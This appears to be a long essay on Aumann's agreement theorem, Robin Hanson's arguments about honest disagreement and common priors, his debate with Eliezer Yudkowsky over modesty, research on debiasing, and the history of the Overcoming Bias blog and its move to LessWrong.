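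John and Mary could have ended up like this in many different situations. In some John had a clear view, and in others he knows a lot about cars, but in each one his information leads him to five years. So a person with John's prior who knew only that one of these situations was real should also say five, because an average of fives is five. By the same argument, a person with Mary's prior and the same knowledge should say three. But John and Mary have the same prior, so this person would have to give two different answers to one question. That is impossible, so John and Mary's final estimates must match.

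Some numbers show what happens on the way. Before looking, John and Mary think the car is equally likely to be old or new. John's glimpse, which is right 80% of the time, suggests an old car. Mary's is right 70% of the time and suggests a new one, and their errors are independent. So John starts by saying there is an 80% chance that the car is old, and Mary says 30%. Each can work out from the other's figure what the other saw, and Bayes' rule then gives both of them the same answer:

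$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%$$

Mary moves further than John because both accept that his eyes are better. If they disagreed about whose eyes were better, they would settle that question of fact in the same way. Their shared estimate is not the simple average of their starting estimates, which would be 55%. If Mary's glimpse had also suggested an old car, her 70% and John's 80% would have combined to 90%, higher than either starting estimate.

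### Foreseeing a disagreement

Real conversations seldom reach a point where everyone is sure that nobody will change his mind again. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, therefore proved a result that applies in the middle of a conversation. If two Bayesians share a prior, neither can tell the other that he expects the other's next estimate to be higher, or lower, than his own.

John, for example, has just said 80% and is waiting for Mary to combine this with what she saw. He calculates a 62% chance that her glimpse also suggested an old car, in which case she will say 90%, and a 38% chance that it suggested a new one, in which case she will say 63%. Her answer is certain to differ from his, but the average of her possible answers, weighted by probability, is exactly 80%.

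The general proof is short. Let $X$ be John's estimate, $Y$ Mary's later estimate, and $Z$ John's present expectation of $Y$. Let $C$ be the set of all situations that fit what the two of them know in common. Over this set, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ all average out to the same number, so

$$\sum_{\omega \in C} p(\omega)\,(Z_\omega - X_\omega) = 0$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the prior probability of situation $\omega$. If John could truthfully announce that he expected Mary to come out higher than him, then $Z - X$ would be positive in every situation in $C$. A sum of positive numbers can't be zero, so he can't truthfully announce it. The result still holds if Mary learns something new in the meantime, whereas fresh information can stop the older theorems from ever reaching agreement.

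People can often predict that others will keep disagreeing with them. If John says a car is six years old and Mary says three, she can safely predict that his next estimate will be above three. If Mary is rational, John is ignoring some of the information in her estimate. Cowen and Hanson report that Hanson and William Nelson found the same persistent disagreement in a laboratory experiment.

Agreement does not have to take long, either. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson uses Hanson's observation in a proof about how many messages two Bayesians need to agree. According to *Agreeing to disagree politically*, they need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. Coming within ten percentage points would take around a hundred short messages.

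### People who cannot do the sums

Nobody can calculate like an ideal Bayesian, and Hanson had worried about this since his doctorate. In May 1997 he told the Extropians list that a discussion there had helped him with a paper called "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information". The paper appeared six years later as *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003). It studies "wannabes", people who want to believe what a Bayesian would believe but make mistakes in working it out. The mistakes can be of any kind and can vary with the circumstances. Hanson requires only that the wannabes know they make mistakes and that their estimates pass some simple consistency checks.

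If two wannabes with a common prior agree to disagree about the age of a car, they must also agree to disagree about an average error, which is how far someone's estimates run too high or too low on average across all the situations that might have arisen. That average is the same whichever situation is real, so what John saw through his window has no bearing on it. In his thesis, Hanson compares this to two people who always use different values for pi, each knowing that the other does. Neither can explain the difference by claiming private information about circles.

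This rules out the most comfortable explanation for a lasting disagreement, that one person knows things the other doesn't. A homeopath has probably read far more about homeopathy than the chemist who dismisses it. But if both were reasonable and trusted each other to be, the chemist would already have taken that reading into account, and the homeopath would have considered the fact that the chemist was still unconvinced.

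Two people can still reason differently about the same evidence, as when two mathematicians look at the same proof and only one believes it. Cowen and Hanson answer that a person who can't tell which way of thinking is most reliable should want to average over many of them. John therefore has a reason to listen to Mary even if she saw nothing that he missed, because her estimate came from a different way of thinking. This answer works well for first impressions of a car, but it is much weaker when one of the mathematicians can point to the faulty line in the proof.

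### The charge of dishonesty

Aumann's theorem holds even under weaker versions of most of its assumptions. John and Mary need not know each other's exact estimates, only which of them has the higher one. They need not be certain that they heard each other correctly, since a small doubt permits only a small disagreement. They may even be full of irrational impulses, as long as some part of each mind corrects for them. But the theorem does require a common prior, because Bayesians who start from different priors can disagree forever.

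A prior belief that one reasons better than other people would explain the disagreements people actually have. Cowen and Hanson point out that human DNA could easily store this single belief, though it is far too small to store an opinion on every subject people argue about. Mood, upbringing and the way a person first came across a topic shift everyone's opinions at random. People who trust their own reasoning more than everyone else's will then defend whatever opinions they ended up with.

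This self-favouring prior is odd. John thinks he reasons better than Mary. He also accepts that people flatter themselves, so he believes that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasons better than John. His estimate of John's abilities therefore depends on whether he is John, although John's IQ, education and eyesight would be the same either way. Cowen and Hanson call the principle he violates "indexical independence".

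Theorists have never agreed on which priors are irrational, so Cowen and Hanson don't claim that such a prior is. They ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading people in their field. Most people laugh at this. They also complain about the judge who stays on a case in which he has an interest and the school administrator who gives his own son a prize. Yet they favor themselves in the same way whenever they dismiss somebody who disagrees with them. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest because these people, though they believe what they say, deceive themselves about why they believe it.

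However, everyday complaints are weak evidence for a standard about priors. People may laugh at the sociologists because simple arithmetic shows that most of them must be wrong. The professors may not be deceiving themselves if some are thinking of their teaching and others of their research.

A rough calculation suggests how rare honest people might be. Cowen and Hanson call a person "meta-rational" if he seeks only the truth, understands the theory of disagreement, and doesn't favour himself. If a fraction $f$ of $N$ people are meta-rational, and each person has $C$ conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other, there should be about $f^2CN/2$ pairs who have stopped disagreeing dishonestly. Among two million academics with a thousand long conversations each, one meta-rational person in ten thousand would produce ten such pairs. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart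 from gurus and their followers. They probably would not have heard of such pairs even if they existed, because two professors who agree about everything do not debate each other in public, and nobody seems to have looked for them.

Cowen and Hanson's academic colleagues who accepted the theory went on disagreeing, including with each other. Several said that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, or would expose them to paralysing self-doubt. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people, when pressed, choose not to be truth-seekers. They see little reason for anyone, including themselves, to feel confident of being an exception, and they do not explain how to become one. Their most practical suggestion is that people look for signs of self-deception, such as emotion, self-interest or an unwillingness to consider counterarguments, and disagree only with those who show more of these signs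 than they do themselves. They admit that self-deceivers would choose whichever signs suited them.

### Where priors come from

Someone who thinks that people can rationally start from different priors can dismiss much of this. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, therefore looked for an argument that such differences are irrational. Suppose a woman is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that an experimenter adjusted her brain to make her think so. She would probably give up the belief. But every prior has some cause, and the ordinary causes may be no better than the experimenter's adjustment.

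Standard models can't express this thought, because everyone in them knows everyone's prior for certain from the start. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, when a person does not yet know which prior he or anyone else will receive. He calls the person's beliefs at this stage a pre-prior, and requires that:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n) = p_i(E)$$

Here $E$ is any event, $q_i$ is the pre-prior of person $i$, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the priors that nature assigns to the $n$ people. The left side is the probability that person $i$ would give to $E$ at the imaginary stage after learning who had received which prior. The right side is the probability of $E$ under his own prior. Hanson calls this condition "pre-rationality". A person who meets it treats his prior as if it were new information.

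A brother who has inherited a gene for optimism might give a new business a 70% chance of success, while his sister, who has a gene for pessimism, gives it 40%. Under Hanson's condition, the brother at the imaginary stage must give the business a 70% chance if he gets the optimistic gene and she gets the other, and a 40% chance if the genes are swapped. So he must believe that the business is more likely to succeed if he is the optimist. But he also knows that siblings inherit genes by chance and that who gets which gene has nothing to do with the business. The two figures should therefore be equal, which is possible only if the siblings' priors agree.

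Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to believe that his own prior would have been different in a different universe, but that his colleague's would not. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums this up as the belief that "my prior had special origins". The argument requires only that each astronomer has consistent beliefs and accepts the usual account of how people come by their inclinations. The two need not share a pre-prior. Eight journals rejected the paper. Twelve years after it appeared, it had 17 of the 3,933 citations to Hanson's work, far fewer than he thought it deserved.

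Few critics have engaged with Hanson's argument. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay from the rationalist community, calls it "not clearly right" but says it would be a strong reason for common priors if it were right. The essay discusses an objection from Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, who imagines a robot whose designer tosses a coin to decide whether it starts out 90% or 10% sure of some claim. The robot knows this and can see that the coin had nothing to do with the claim, so it fails Hanson's condition. Averaging the two starting points to get 50% might seem fair, but that answer depends on which numbers the designer happened to choose. If he had chosen 90% and 30%, the average would be 60%. Hanson gives people a good reason to distrust a prior that was set by chance, but his condition doesn't determine which prior should replace it.

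### Other ways to disagree honestly

Economists remain divided on common priors. Aumann and the game theorist John Harsanyi held that differences in belief should come only from differences in information, but others, such as Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul, were not convinced. Cowen and Hanson reply that evidence seldom settles a question completely, so anyone who accepts every prior must accept almost every belief as rational. This is true, but one can reject absurd priors without requiring everyone to share the same one.

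The philosopher Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, how each of them updates it, that each learns only true things, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Lederman shows that weakening any of these assumptions can let people disagree openly, even when they share a prior and update it correctly.

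The car example can illustrate the assumption about priors. John and Mary both start from even odds, but neither is sure that the other did. John thinks Mary is nine times as likely to have started at 30% and seen nothing useful as to have started at even odds and seen useful evidence. Her estimate therefore tells him very little, and he moves only from 80% to 79%. If Mary has a matching suspicion about him, she moves from 30% to 31%. Further announcements won't help, because John and Mary would each say the same thing whether or not the suspicions were correct.

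Lederman is right that the usual slogan leaves out a great deal, but the loophole is less useful in practice, because John and Mary could close it by telling each other their starting beliefs. It stays open only if they don't believe each other, and a person who distrusts everyone's starting beliefs except his own is the kind of person Cowen and Hanson had in mind. Lederman also assumes that scientists and jurors can rationally go on disagreeing after long discussion, and looks for a theory that allows it, whereas Hanson thinks the existing theory is sound and the people who go on disagreeing are at fault.

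A related objection is that common knowledge hardly ever occurs. Lederman thinks it is rarer than people often claim, and his dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that it matters little for explaining social behaviour. This is a bigger problem for Aumann's original theorem than for Hanson's version, which needs only one announcement that the other person reliably hears. The objection also applies more to strangers who read about each other's opinions than to two people arguing face to face.

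The most common excuse for continuing to disagree is distrust. In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, Hal Finney considers two rational and honest people who each doubt that the other is rational and honest. They can reasonably disagree forever, but Finney observes that they then lack the mutual respect people usually claim when they agree to disagree. Under the theory, people cannot both respect an opponent's judgment and ignore it.

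Some evidence suggests that people distrust each other too much. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and a co-author asked why disagreement can persist even after everyone knows about it. In their experiment, subjects discounted information when it reached them through other people's choices, but not when they saw it directly. Such distrust is reasonable if other people often choose badly, but the researchers thought their subjects took it too far.

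### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this for years before they took it to the blog. Hanson posted *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* on 28 November 2006, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page. He thought the philosopher Peter van Inwagen had given an inadequate reason for disagreeing with David Lewis. Van Inwagen admitted that Lewis was at least his equal, but concluded that he himself must have some insight that he couldn't put into words.

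Yudkowsky replied on 10 December by attacking what he called the Modesty Argument, which holds that two people who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons should each move towards the other until they agree. He conceded that ideal Bayesians end up agreeing, but not by trying to agree. Five accurate maps of a city will match, he argued, but so can five useless ones that someone draws in his living room with the curtains closed. In the same way, people who force their opinions to match reach agreement without the good reasoning that leads ideal Bayesians to it.

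The obvious defence of compromise is that it improves average accuracy. Suppose one person gives natural selection a 99% chance of being true and a creationist gives it 1%. If natural selection is true, their scores under the logarithmic scoring rule are −0.01 and −4.61, for an average of −2.31. If both move to 50%, each scores −0.69. The average is much better, but only because the creationist gains far more than the other person loses. Yudkowsky called this altruism. He wrote that he might sign a contract to compromise in this way out of kindness, but that it would give him no reason to think creationism was 50% likely to be true.

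Hanson's side answers that, from a neutral position, neither person knows whether he is the one who is right, and the creationist is just as confident. Yudkowsky replied that the symmetry is false. A person who is dreaming may be convinced that he is awake, but this gives a person who is awake no reason to doubt it. He also described a customer of the phone company Verizon who spent a long call trying to explain that 0.002 dollars is not the same as 0.002 cents. Five levels of staff told him he was wrong. Yudkowsky thought it would be absurd for the customer to begin doubting his arithmetic.

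Yudkowsky had once reasoned that if people are right only 70% of the time when they feel 99% sure, he should treat his own 99% as 70%. He changed his mind after imagining the first superintelligent machine. Nearly everyone who had ever claimed to be superintelligent would have been a mental patient, but the machine would be foolish to conclude that it was probably one too.

Hanson replied later in the comments that he could criticise disagreements without having a perfect procedure for resolving them. Someone who gives a claim a 30% chance and its opposite a 90% chance has clearly made a mistake. Scaling the figures down to 25% and 75% would be a reasonable correction, though not always the best one, and he saw moving to a middle opinion as the same kind of correction. He then asked how people can know that they are in a case like the customer's. Feeling obviously right can't be enough, he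 argued, because people feel that way far too often. Hanson guessed that Verizon's staff are usually right when a customer disputes a bill, and that the recording became famous because this time they were wrong.

Another commenter pointed out that the customer had more than a feeling that he was right. He might have good test scores in mathematics, and he knew that the staff all relied on the same computer display and had reasons not to admit a costly mistake. This is the best resolution anyone offered. Outside evidence about who is likely to be reasoning well can justify ignoring five people, but the customer must have such evidence and be willing to accept it when it favors them instead.

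By this stage the two men's views were closer than their examples suggest. Hanson allowed people to disagree with someone who showed clearer signs of self-deception, and Yudkowsky agreed that modesty was sometimes wise. They disagreed about who needs to justify himself. Hanson thought that a person who disagrees with an apparent equal needs some independent reason to believe he is the more reliable one. Yudkowsky preferred to judge each case separately. He knew that he might favour himself, but deferring every time seemed much worse. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain where the Modesty Argument went wrong. He had also noticed that its supporters seldom gave up their own unpopular theories, on the grounds that science benefits when researchers pursue them.

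Hanson and Yudkowsky went on disagreeing, most publicly in 2008, when they wrote many posts on the blog about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky returned to modesty in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which criticized a wider habit of assuming that one can't know better than experts and institutions. He advised asking, field by field, whether the people in charge have reasons to get the answer right. He argued that few people should expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots an error there can profit by correcting it. But no outsider can make money by correcting a central bank, so he thought it reasonable to believe that he knew of a better policy than the Bank of Japan's, as long as he checked such beliefs against events.

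This is a better argument than the one about dreamers, because it gives a reason for an error to persist that doesn't depend on the critic's opinion of himself. It can still go wrong, because almost every institution has some bad incentives, and a person who wants to disagree will usually find one. Defenders of modesty add that expert opinion may already take into account the consideration that impresses the critic, in which case he counts it twice. Hanson replied to the book in *Why Be Contrarian?*, where he described himself as a contrarian in many ways and called Yudkowsky "even more contrarian than I".

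Yudkowsky made one exception in the book. He had worked with Anna Salamon on workshops that taught people to reason better, and her approach had succeeded where his own plan had failed. He learned from this to avoid disagreeing with her whenever the disagreement would be common knowledge between them.

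## The Overcoming Bias blog, 2006 to 2009

In 2005 Hanson sent his acquaintances a list of ten projects and asked which he should take up next. A book on disagreement won, and a book on idea futures came a close second. He had just received tenure, so he was free to make an odd choice, and on 20 November 2006 he started a group blog instead. One of its fourteen authors, who ran a site about prediction markets, announced the blog there in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*. In the same post, this author complained that the poll had encouraged people to vote for the disagreement book by telling them it was already Hanson's plan.

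### Fourteen authors and an editor

The banner of Overcoming Bias showed part of a Victorian painting by John William Waterhouse, in which Ulysses listens to the Sirens while tied to his ship's mast. Ulysses knows he will fail to resist the song, so he has his crew tie him up and plug their own ears rather than training himself to resist. He therefore represents Hanson's approach to bias better than Yudkowsky's.

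The blog appeared under the name of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Three days after the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) reprinted its opening statement and named Hanson, Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the founders. (Transhumanists hope to use technology to change human nature.) The statement proposed that people who want to be right spend slightly less effort studying each subject and slightly more learning how to be less biased in general. It promised discussion of self-deception, statistics, tools for gathering data, and institutions that might discourage bias.

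Anyone could comment on most posts, but Hanson chose the authors. Applicants had to send him a link to a thoughtful essay they had written on the blog's subject, which could have already appeared elsewhere. He preferred to call the site a forum because he wanted its authors to talk mainly to each other while outsiders listened and joined in. To keep those outsiders reading, he asked authors in *Contributors* to make half of their posts accessible to a wide audience and to keep each post to a screenful of text. He thought a group that discussed only Bayesian theory and never dealt with a real bias would look less than serious about its cause. When someone objected that some ideas need more room, he answered that even the most technical papers have a hundred-word abstract.

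Hanson was the blog's main writer at first. According to the LessWrong Wiki's list of early posts, nine people published 48 posts in the first 25 days, of which Hanson wrote 24, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five. Finney reported the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts with one big idea forecast politics worse than chance, while flexible and tentative ones did better. Bostrom defended proverbs that contradict each other, since a rash person and a timid one need opposite advice. Hanson asked why American academics included five Democrats for every Republican when the general population was about evenly split, and whether professors knew more or had social reasons for their politics. Other posts covered science fiction, genetically modified food and the friendliness of suburbs, and the law professor Paul Gowder contributed a defence of bias.

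### What counts as a bias

Five days after the blog began, its contributors started to argue about what "bias" means. Hanson had said in passing that a bias is just an avoidable systematic error. In *What exactly is bias?*, Bostrom asked what makes an error avoidable. Suppose a woman who has never heard of overconfidence rates herself above average at nearly everything. She could have avoided the error by learning some psychology, but in that sense Socrates was biased about biology, because he had never heard of evolution. If she then reads all about overconfidence and still can't stop overrating herself, her error would be unavoidable, yet it still seems to be a bias.

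Bostrom suggested that a bias is any influence other than reason that consistently pushes a person's beliefs about some subject in one direction. By this definition, a biased belief can be true. Bostrom would call a vain man biased even if he happened to be as talented as he thinks, because he believes it for a bad reason. A systematic error can also occur without bias, if someone reasons well from a broad assumption that looked plausible on her evidence but turned out to be false.

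Hanson replied the next day in *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?*. He argued that if human minds existed only to reduce error, everyone would already be doing it all the time, and a group devoted to reducing error would have nothing to add. But beliefs also serve other purposes, such as making other people like and respect us. A man who thinks too well of himself persuades others to think well of him too. He could correct this without studying his own abilities, by remembering to be more modest, if he was willing to lose some of their admiration. Hanson therefore proposed that "bias" should usually mean "cheaply avoidable error". When the bloggers needed more precision, the term would mean error that people can avoid by giving up the other benefits of a belief.

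A commenter asked what to call errors that take a lot of effort to avoid, and where to draw the line between those and errors that are easy to avoid. Hanson accepted that "overcoming error" would have been a cleaner name for the project. He had avoided it because it didn't suggest why anyone should expect to succeed.

Yudkowsky took a third position on the same day. In *What's a Bias?*, the later, revised version of his post, he describes cognitive biases as obstacles to truth that come from the shape of our mental machinery rather than from a lack of information or computing power. By this definition, Plato's ignorance of relativity was not a bias. But if Plato believed that philosophers would make the best kings because he was a philosopher, and because humans have an inborn urge to promote themselves, that was a bias, whether or not anybody had warned him. Yudkowsky excluded errors that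 people learn from their parents or culture, since he wanted the word only for machinery that all humans share.

That last restriction is hard to apply, because researchers would have to test every culture before they could call anything a bias by Yudkowsky's definition. One reader recalled a textbook reporting that a common bias was stronger in Western subjects than in Chinese and Japanese ones. Bostrom's definition handles the hard cases best, but it requires a prior account of what is rational. Hanson's is the weakest as philosophy, because it implies that the woman who can't shake off her illusion isn't biased if her error would take a lot of effort to fix.

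Hanson concluded in the comments that every approach to defining bias ran into problems when anyone tried to be precise, and that he would look for concrete examples instead. Yudkowsky was also willing to drop the term if it proved unhelpful. Their definitions still hint at the remedies each man later favoured. Yudkowsky attributed biases to faulty mental machinery, which people might learn to operate better, while Hanson attributed them to a trade between truth and other people's approval, which someone would have to address by changing the incentives.

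### Confident managers and dishonest students

On 5 December Hanson offered some evidence about those terms in *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers*, which describes an experiment from *Better Sure than Safe?* by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken. The participants were 37 software professionals with some experience of managing projects, all at a Norwegian company that made financial and e-commerce applications. They had to imagine that two developers had estimated the work involved in the same five tasks, each giving a range that the developer was 90% sure would contain the true figure. One developer was overconfident, and the other was more realistic about the uncertainty. The professionals preferred the overconfident one, although they could tell that the other understood uncertainty better.

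Hanson accepted the explanation that bosses treat confidence as a sign of competence. A developer who learns to give honest ranges may therefore damage her career. The experiment was small and its developers were imaginary, but a consultant who read the post said he had seen the same thing in many large organisations, where managers punished realism and forgave foolish optimism. Hanson asked him whether a company could make more money by rewarding accurate people. If so, some company should already have done it. The consultant thought start-ups did reward them and that this was partly why they beat bigger rivals, though he admitted he was relying on impressions.

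Finney offered another explanation. Managers are often too cautious, because a failed project hurts them more than a successful one helps. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 60% chance of bringing in $200,000. It is worth $20,000 on average, but a manager who fears for his job will approve it only if he thinks the chance is at least 70%. If overconfidence makes him estimate 75%, he approves it, and the company gains on average. If training corrects only his overconfidence, he rejects the project and the company loses that gain.

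Hanson had made the general point the day before, in a post called "Seen vs. Unseen Biases". People notice only some of their biases, and those may be cancelling out ones they don't notice. A woman whose estimates of her expenses are $100 too low for one reason and $80 too high for another is wrong by only $20. If she discovers the second bias and removes it, she is wrong by $100. Hanson warned readers not to use this as an excuse for doing nothing, but it is a problem for anyone trying to correct biases one at a time, as most psychology courses and most of the blog's readers were.

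Another early post, "Moral Overconfidence", drew on a survey in which students admitted to cheating, lying and stealing, yet 75% of them thought they were more ethical than their peers. They rated themselves highly despite knowing about their own misconduct, which fits Hanson's view that people hold flattering beliefs because those beliefs are useful, and that more facts won't necessarily change their minds.

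In "Beware Heritable Beliefs", Hanson discussed opinions that run in families for genetic reasons. Researchers look for these by comparing twins. If identical twins agree about a question much more often than fraternal twins do, genes probably influence the answer. Hanson advised people to examine such opinions with extra care, for much the same reason that he distrusts a prior someone got by chance. The advice is sound only as a warning, since a true opinion can also be heritable. If intelligence is partly genetic, and intelligent people are better at solving a mathematical puzzle, identical twins will tend to agree about the answer.

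### A martial art or a market

In a 2007 talk that Econlib (2007) summarised, Hanson argued that people should work on being less biased before joining a cause, because anyone with a cause has opponents, and those opponents are usually more right than people think. A reader objected that reasonable people would leave their causes to work on their biases while unreasonable people stayed, so the unreasonable causes would win. In reply to an earlier comment, Hanson had said that the argument depends on how large the biases are. If people choose their causes very badly, losing a few campaigners matters little in comparison.

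The following month, Hanson set out the assumptions behind the project in a seven-step argument, which Econlib also published. He argued that some errors are specific to one subject while others follow general patterns, and that we can find workable ways to correct many of them by changing how we think or how our institutions operate. He added that correcting a general pattern often takes less effort than fixing mistakes one by one. Yudkowsky agreed with nearly all of this, but he focused on how people think, while Hanson focused on institutions.

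Yudkowsky had chosen his subject in his first post, on 22 November 2006, where he compared rationality to a martial art. He argued that anyone with a normal brain might learn to use it properly, just as anyone with a normal hand can learn to make a fist without having huge muscles. He thought that every city had martial arts schools but no schools of rationality partly because rationality is hard to check. A teacher can see whether a karate student breaks a board and what her hand did wrong, but nobody can watch a student weigh evidence. Yudkowsky hoped that Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, together with probability theory and evolutionary psychology, finally gave people enough knowledge to develop the art. He conceded that this might be like inventing a way to fight from a textbook of physics and anatomy.

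Yudkowsky ignored Hanson's request for brevity. In November 2007 alone he wrote 40,965 words of posts, and complained of being tired. The essays built on each other and linked back to earlier ones, so a reader who started in the middle had many earlier ones to read. Later known as the Sequences, they cover probability, evolution, quantum mechanics, the use of words and many other subjects. Yudkowsky published them as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015.

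The practical advice in the essays is often simple. People underestimate how long a project will take, so they should ask how long similar projects took and ignore what seems special about their own. Yudkowsky warns that the answer will sound hideously long and tells them to believe it. He also has little patience with readers who enjoy admitting their faults. In a passage that Econlib quoted, he retells an old joke in which a rabbi and a cantor cry out that they are nothing before God. When the janitor does the same, the rabbi whispers, "Look who thinks he's nothing." Yudkowsky's moral is that people should celebrate only when they have less to confess.

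Hanson answered the martial arts comparison in March 2009, in *Rational Me or We*. Training to fight makes sense for someone who expects to be alone and unarmed in a dark alley, but most people stay safe by living in peaceful places and paying others to keep order. He saw the same choice in the search for truth. With subsidised prediction markets, each person could study the topics she knew best and rely on market prices for everything else. Nobody would have to learn to resist every bias, because specialists could each look for signs of one bias in the prices and earn money by correcting it. He thought such institutions would be easier to design than a test of an isolated person's rationality.

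The comparison leaves out much of ordinary life. One reader observed that a bystander who knows first aid can save a heart patient before the ambulance arrives, even though the paramedics are more skilled. There will be no market on whether a particular woman should marry a particular man, or whether he should worry about the pain in his chest. *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that success in life depends on personal choices even when experts are available, and that better institutions are a distant and speculative hope.

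Another reader asked who would accept the new institutions. Doctors sincerely believe they care about the truth, the reader argued, but if a market price contradicted their practice, they would just as sincerely dismiss the market as silly. Some people would therefore have to become more rational first. Yudkowsky agreed, and pointed to what had happened to the Policy Analysis Market. He expected to build better systems out of "smarter bricks", and thought an institution that needed a million rational supporters would not find them. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky sounded like an isolated survivalist among aliens, and asked to hear about these better systems once Yudkowsky had some.

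Both had a point. The 2003 scandal supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good institution can fail because the public misunderstands it. But the senators who had the market cancelled were responding to voters and headlines, and teaching the senators probability would not have changed what was popular.

Hanson later went further and advised his readers not to present themselves as rationalists at all. He argued that almost nobody can force himself to see every subject honestly, so people should save their very limited capacity for rationality for the subjects that matter most. Scott Alexander, who had become one of LessWrong's best-known writers, disagreed in *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014). Vigilance about small matters is wasteful if it uses up a limited supply of rationality, but if rationality is more like a habit, people acquire it by practicing on small matters. This is partly a factual question,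 and psychologists have some evidence about it.

### What training has achieved

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman, one of the founders of research on cognitive bias, recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a school course on judgment and decision-making. After a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to estimate how long the book would take to finish. All the estimates fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculums, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave an estimate similar to everyone else's. The team heard the figures and carried on as before. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

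A group writing a textbook about bad judgment had the right statistics and failed to act on them. This is only one story, but it fits Hanson's suspicion that knowing about bias does little by itself.

Feedback can do more to reduce overconfidence. Magne Jørgensen and Karl Halvor Teigen asked 12 software professionals to estimate the effort that 30 past tasks had required, giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure. The professionals learned the true figure after each answer. Their ranges contained it 64% of the time on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. They were still overconfident after twenty rounds of immediate feedback, which is far more practice than most jobs offer.

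Reflection without a score seems to help less. In another Norwegian trial, half of 20 software professionals spent at least 30 minutes after each task analysing what they could learn from their estimates. They did no better than the other half at estimating effort or at judging their own uncertainty. In four further experiments, professionals who worked more on identifying a project's risks became more optimistic about it. The samples were small, but the results give some reason to doubt that thinking hard about bias makes people less biased.

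Training designed to reduce bias has a better record. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues gave people a single session in which they either played a computer game or watched a video about three biases. In one of the two experiments, these included anchoring, the effect that Tversky and Kahneman had shown with a wheel of fortune. The game, which offered practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times. Earlier attempts at training had mostly failed, so these are good results for one session, though players kept most of their bias.

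It is less certain that people use such training without a reminder. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this with 290 graduate students who played the game at different times in their course. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was part of the research. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. However, the business case was a classroom exercise, and no one has followed the students into their jobs. In a 2021 review, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found 12 adequate studies of whether training effects last at least two weeks, and only one of whether they carry over to different tasks and settings.

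The results support Yudkowsky on the main question, since training can make people less biased, but they suggest that his method was not the best one. The successful programmes made people practise and showed them their mistakes, whereas the Sequences are essays. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether reading them reduces bias. Yudkowsky had himself identified the problem of missing feedback when he wrote about the board that a karate student breaks, and some LessWrong users later tried to solve it by scoring their forecasts.

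Hanson's remedy does not remove bias either. Bo Cowgill and his colleagues studied markets in which Google employees bet on the company's prospects, and found that prices were too optimistic overall, especially at first. New employees were particularly overconfident. Traders in the replication markets were also too hopeful about their own fields. But a market gives somebody a reason to correct the error, and at Google the optimism did fade with time. Training can't provide that reason, so a developer who has learned to give honest ranges will soon stop if her boss keeps promoting overconfident colleagues.

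### The move to LessWrong

As the readership grew, it began to behave like a group. In August 2007 a former commenter told Econlib's readers that the blog had become an echo chamber whose most prominent writers lacked humility. Another reader suspected he was annoyed because they had dismissed his case for psychic powers. But Hanson himself worried about the pleasure people take in sharing an unusual belief with their friends. Econlib quotes him calling this feeling "EVIL" and telling readers to learn to be horrified by it. The Econlib blogger asked whether Hanson should then stop holding meetings of Overcoming Bias readers around the world.

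By late 2008 the blog was getting more than 250,000 page views a month, and both of its main writers wanted to do less. Yudkowsky set out the options in *Whither OB*. They could recruit about seven people to write one post a week each, open the site to posts by readers, or close it and keep the archive. He wanted to try opening it to readers. The most popular post so far was by an occasional contributor, Kai Chang, and described a professor who put one false statement into every lecture and challenged students to find it. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a tenth of the readers had one story that good, a site where anyone could write would be worth having. The Future of Humanity Institute and his own Singularity Institute offered to pay for the software.

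Many readers were doubtful because they had watched other sites decline as they grew. Several asked Yudkowsky and Hanson to write less often instead, since they couldn't keep up. Yudkowsky went ahead with a site he called LessWrong, built on Reddit's code, which let readers vote posts and comments up or down. Under the original plan, editors would promote its best posts to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as its front page.

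The new site opened in early 2009, and Yudkowsky's old posts moved there as its initial content. Other contributors followed him, according to the LessWrong Wiki. The site banned discussion of artificial intelligence at first. One reader of Hanson's March post complained that he could not explain why he agreed with it without breaking the ban.

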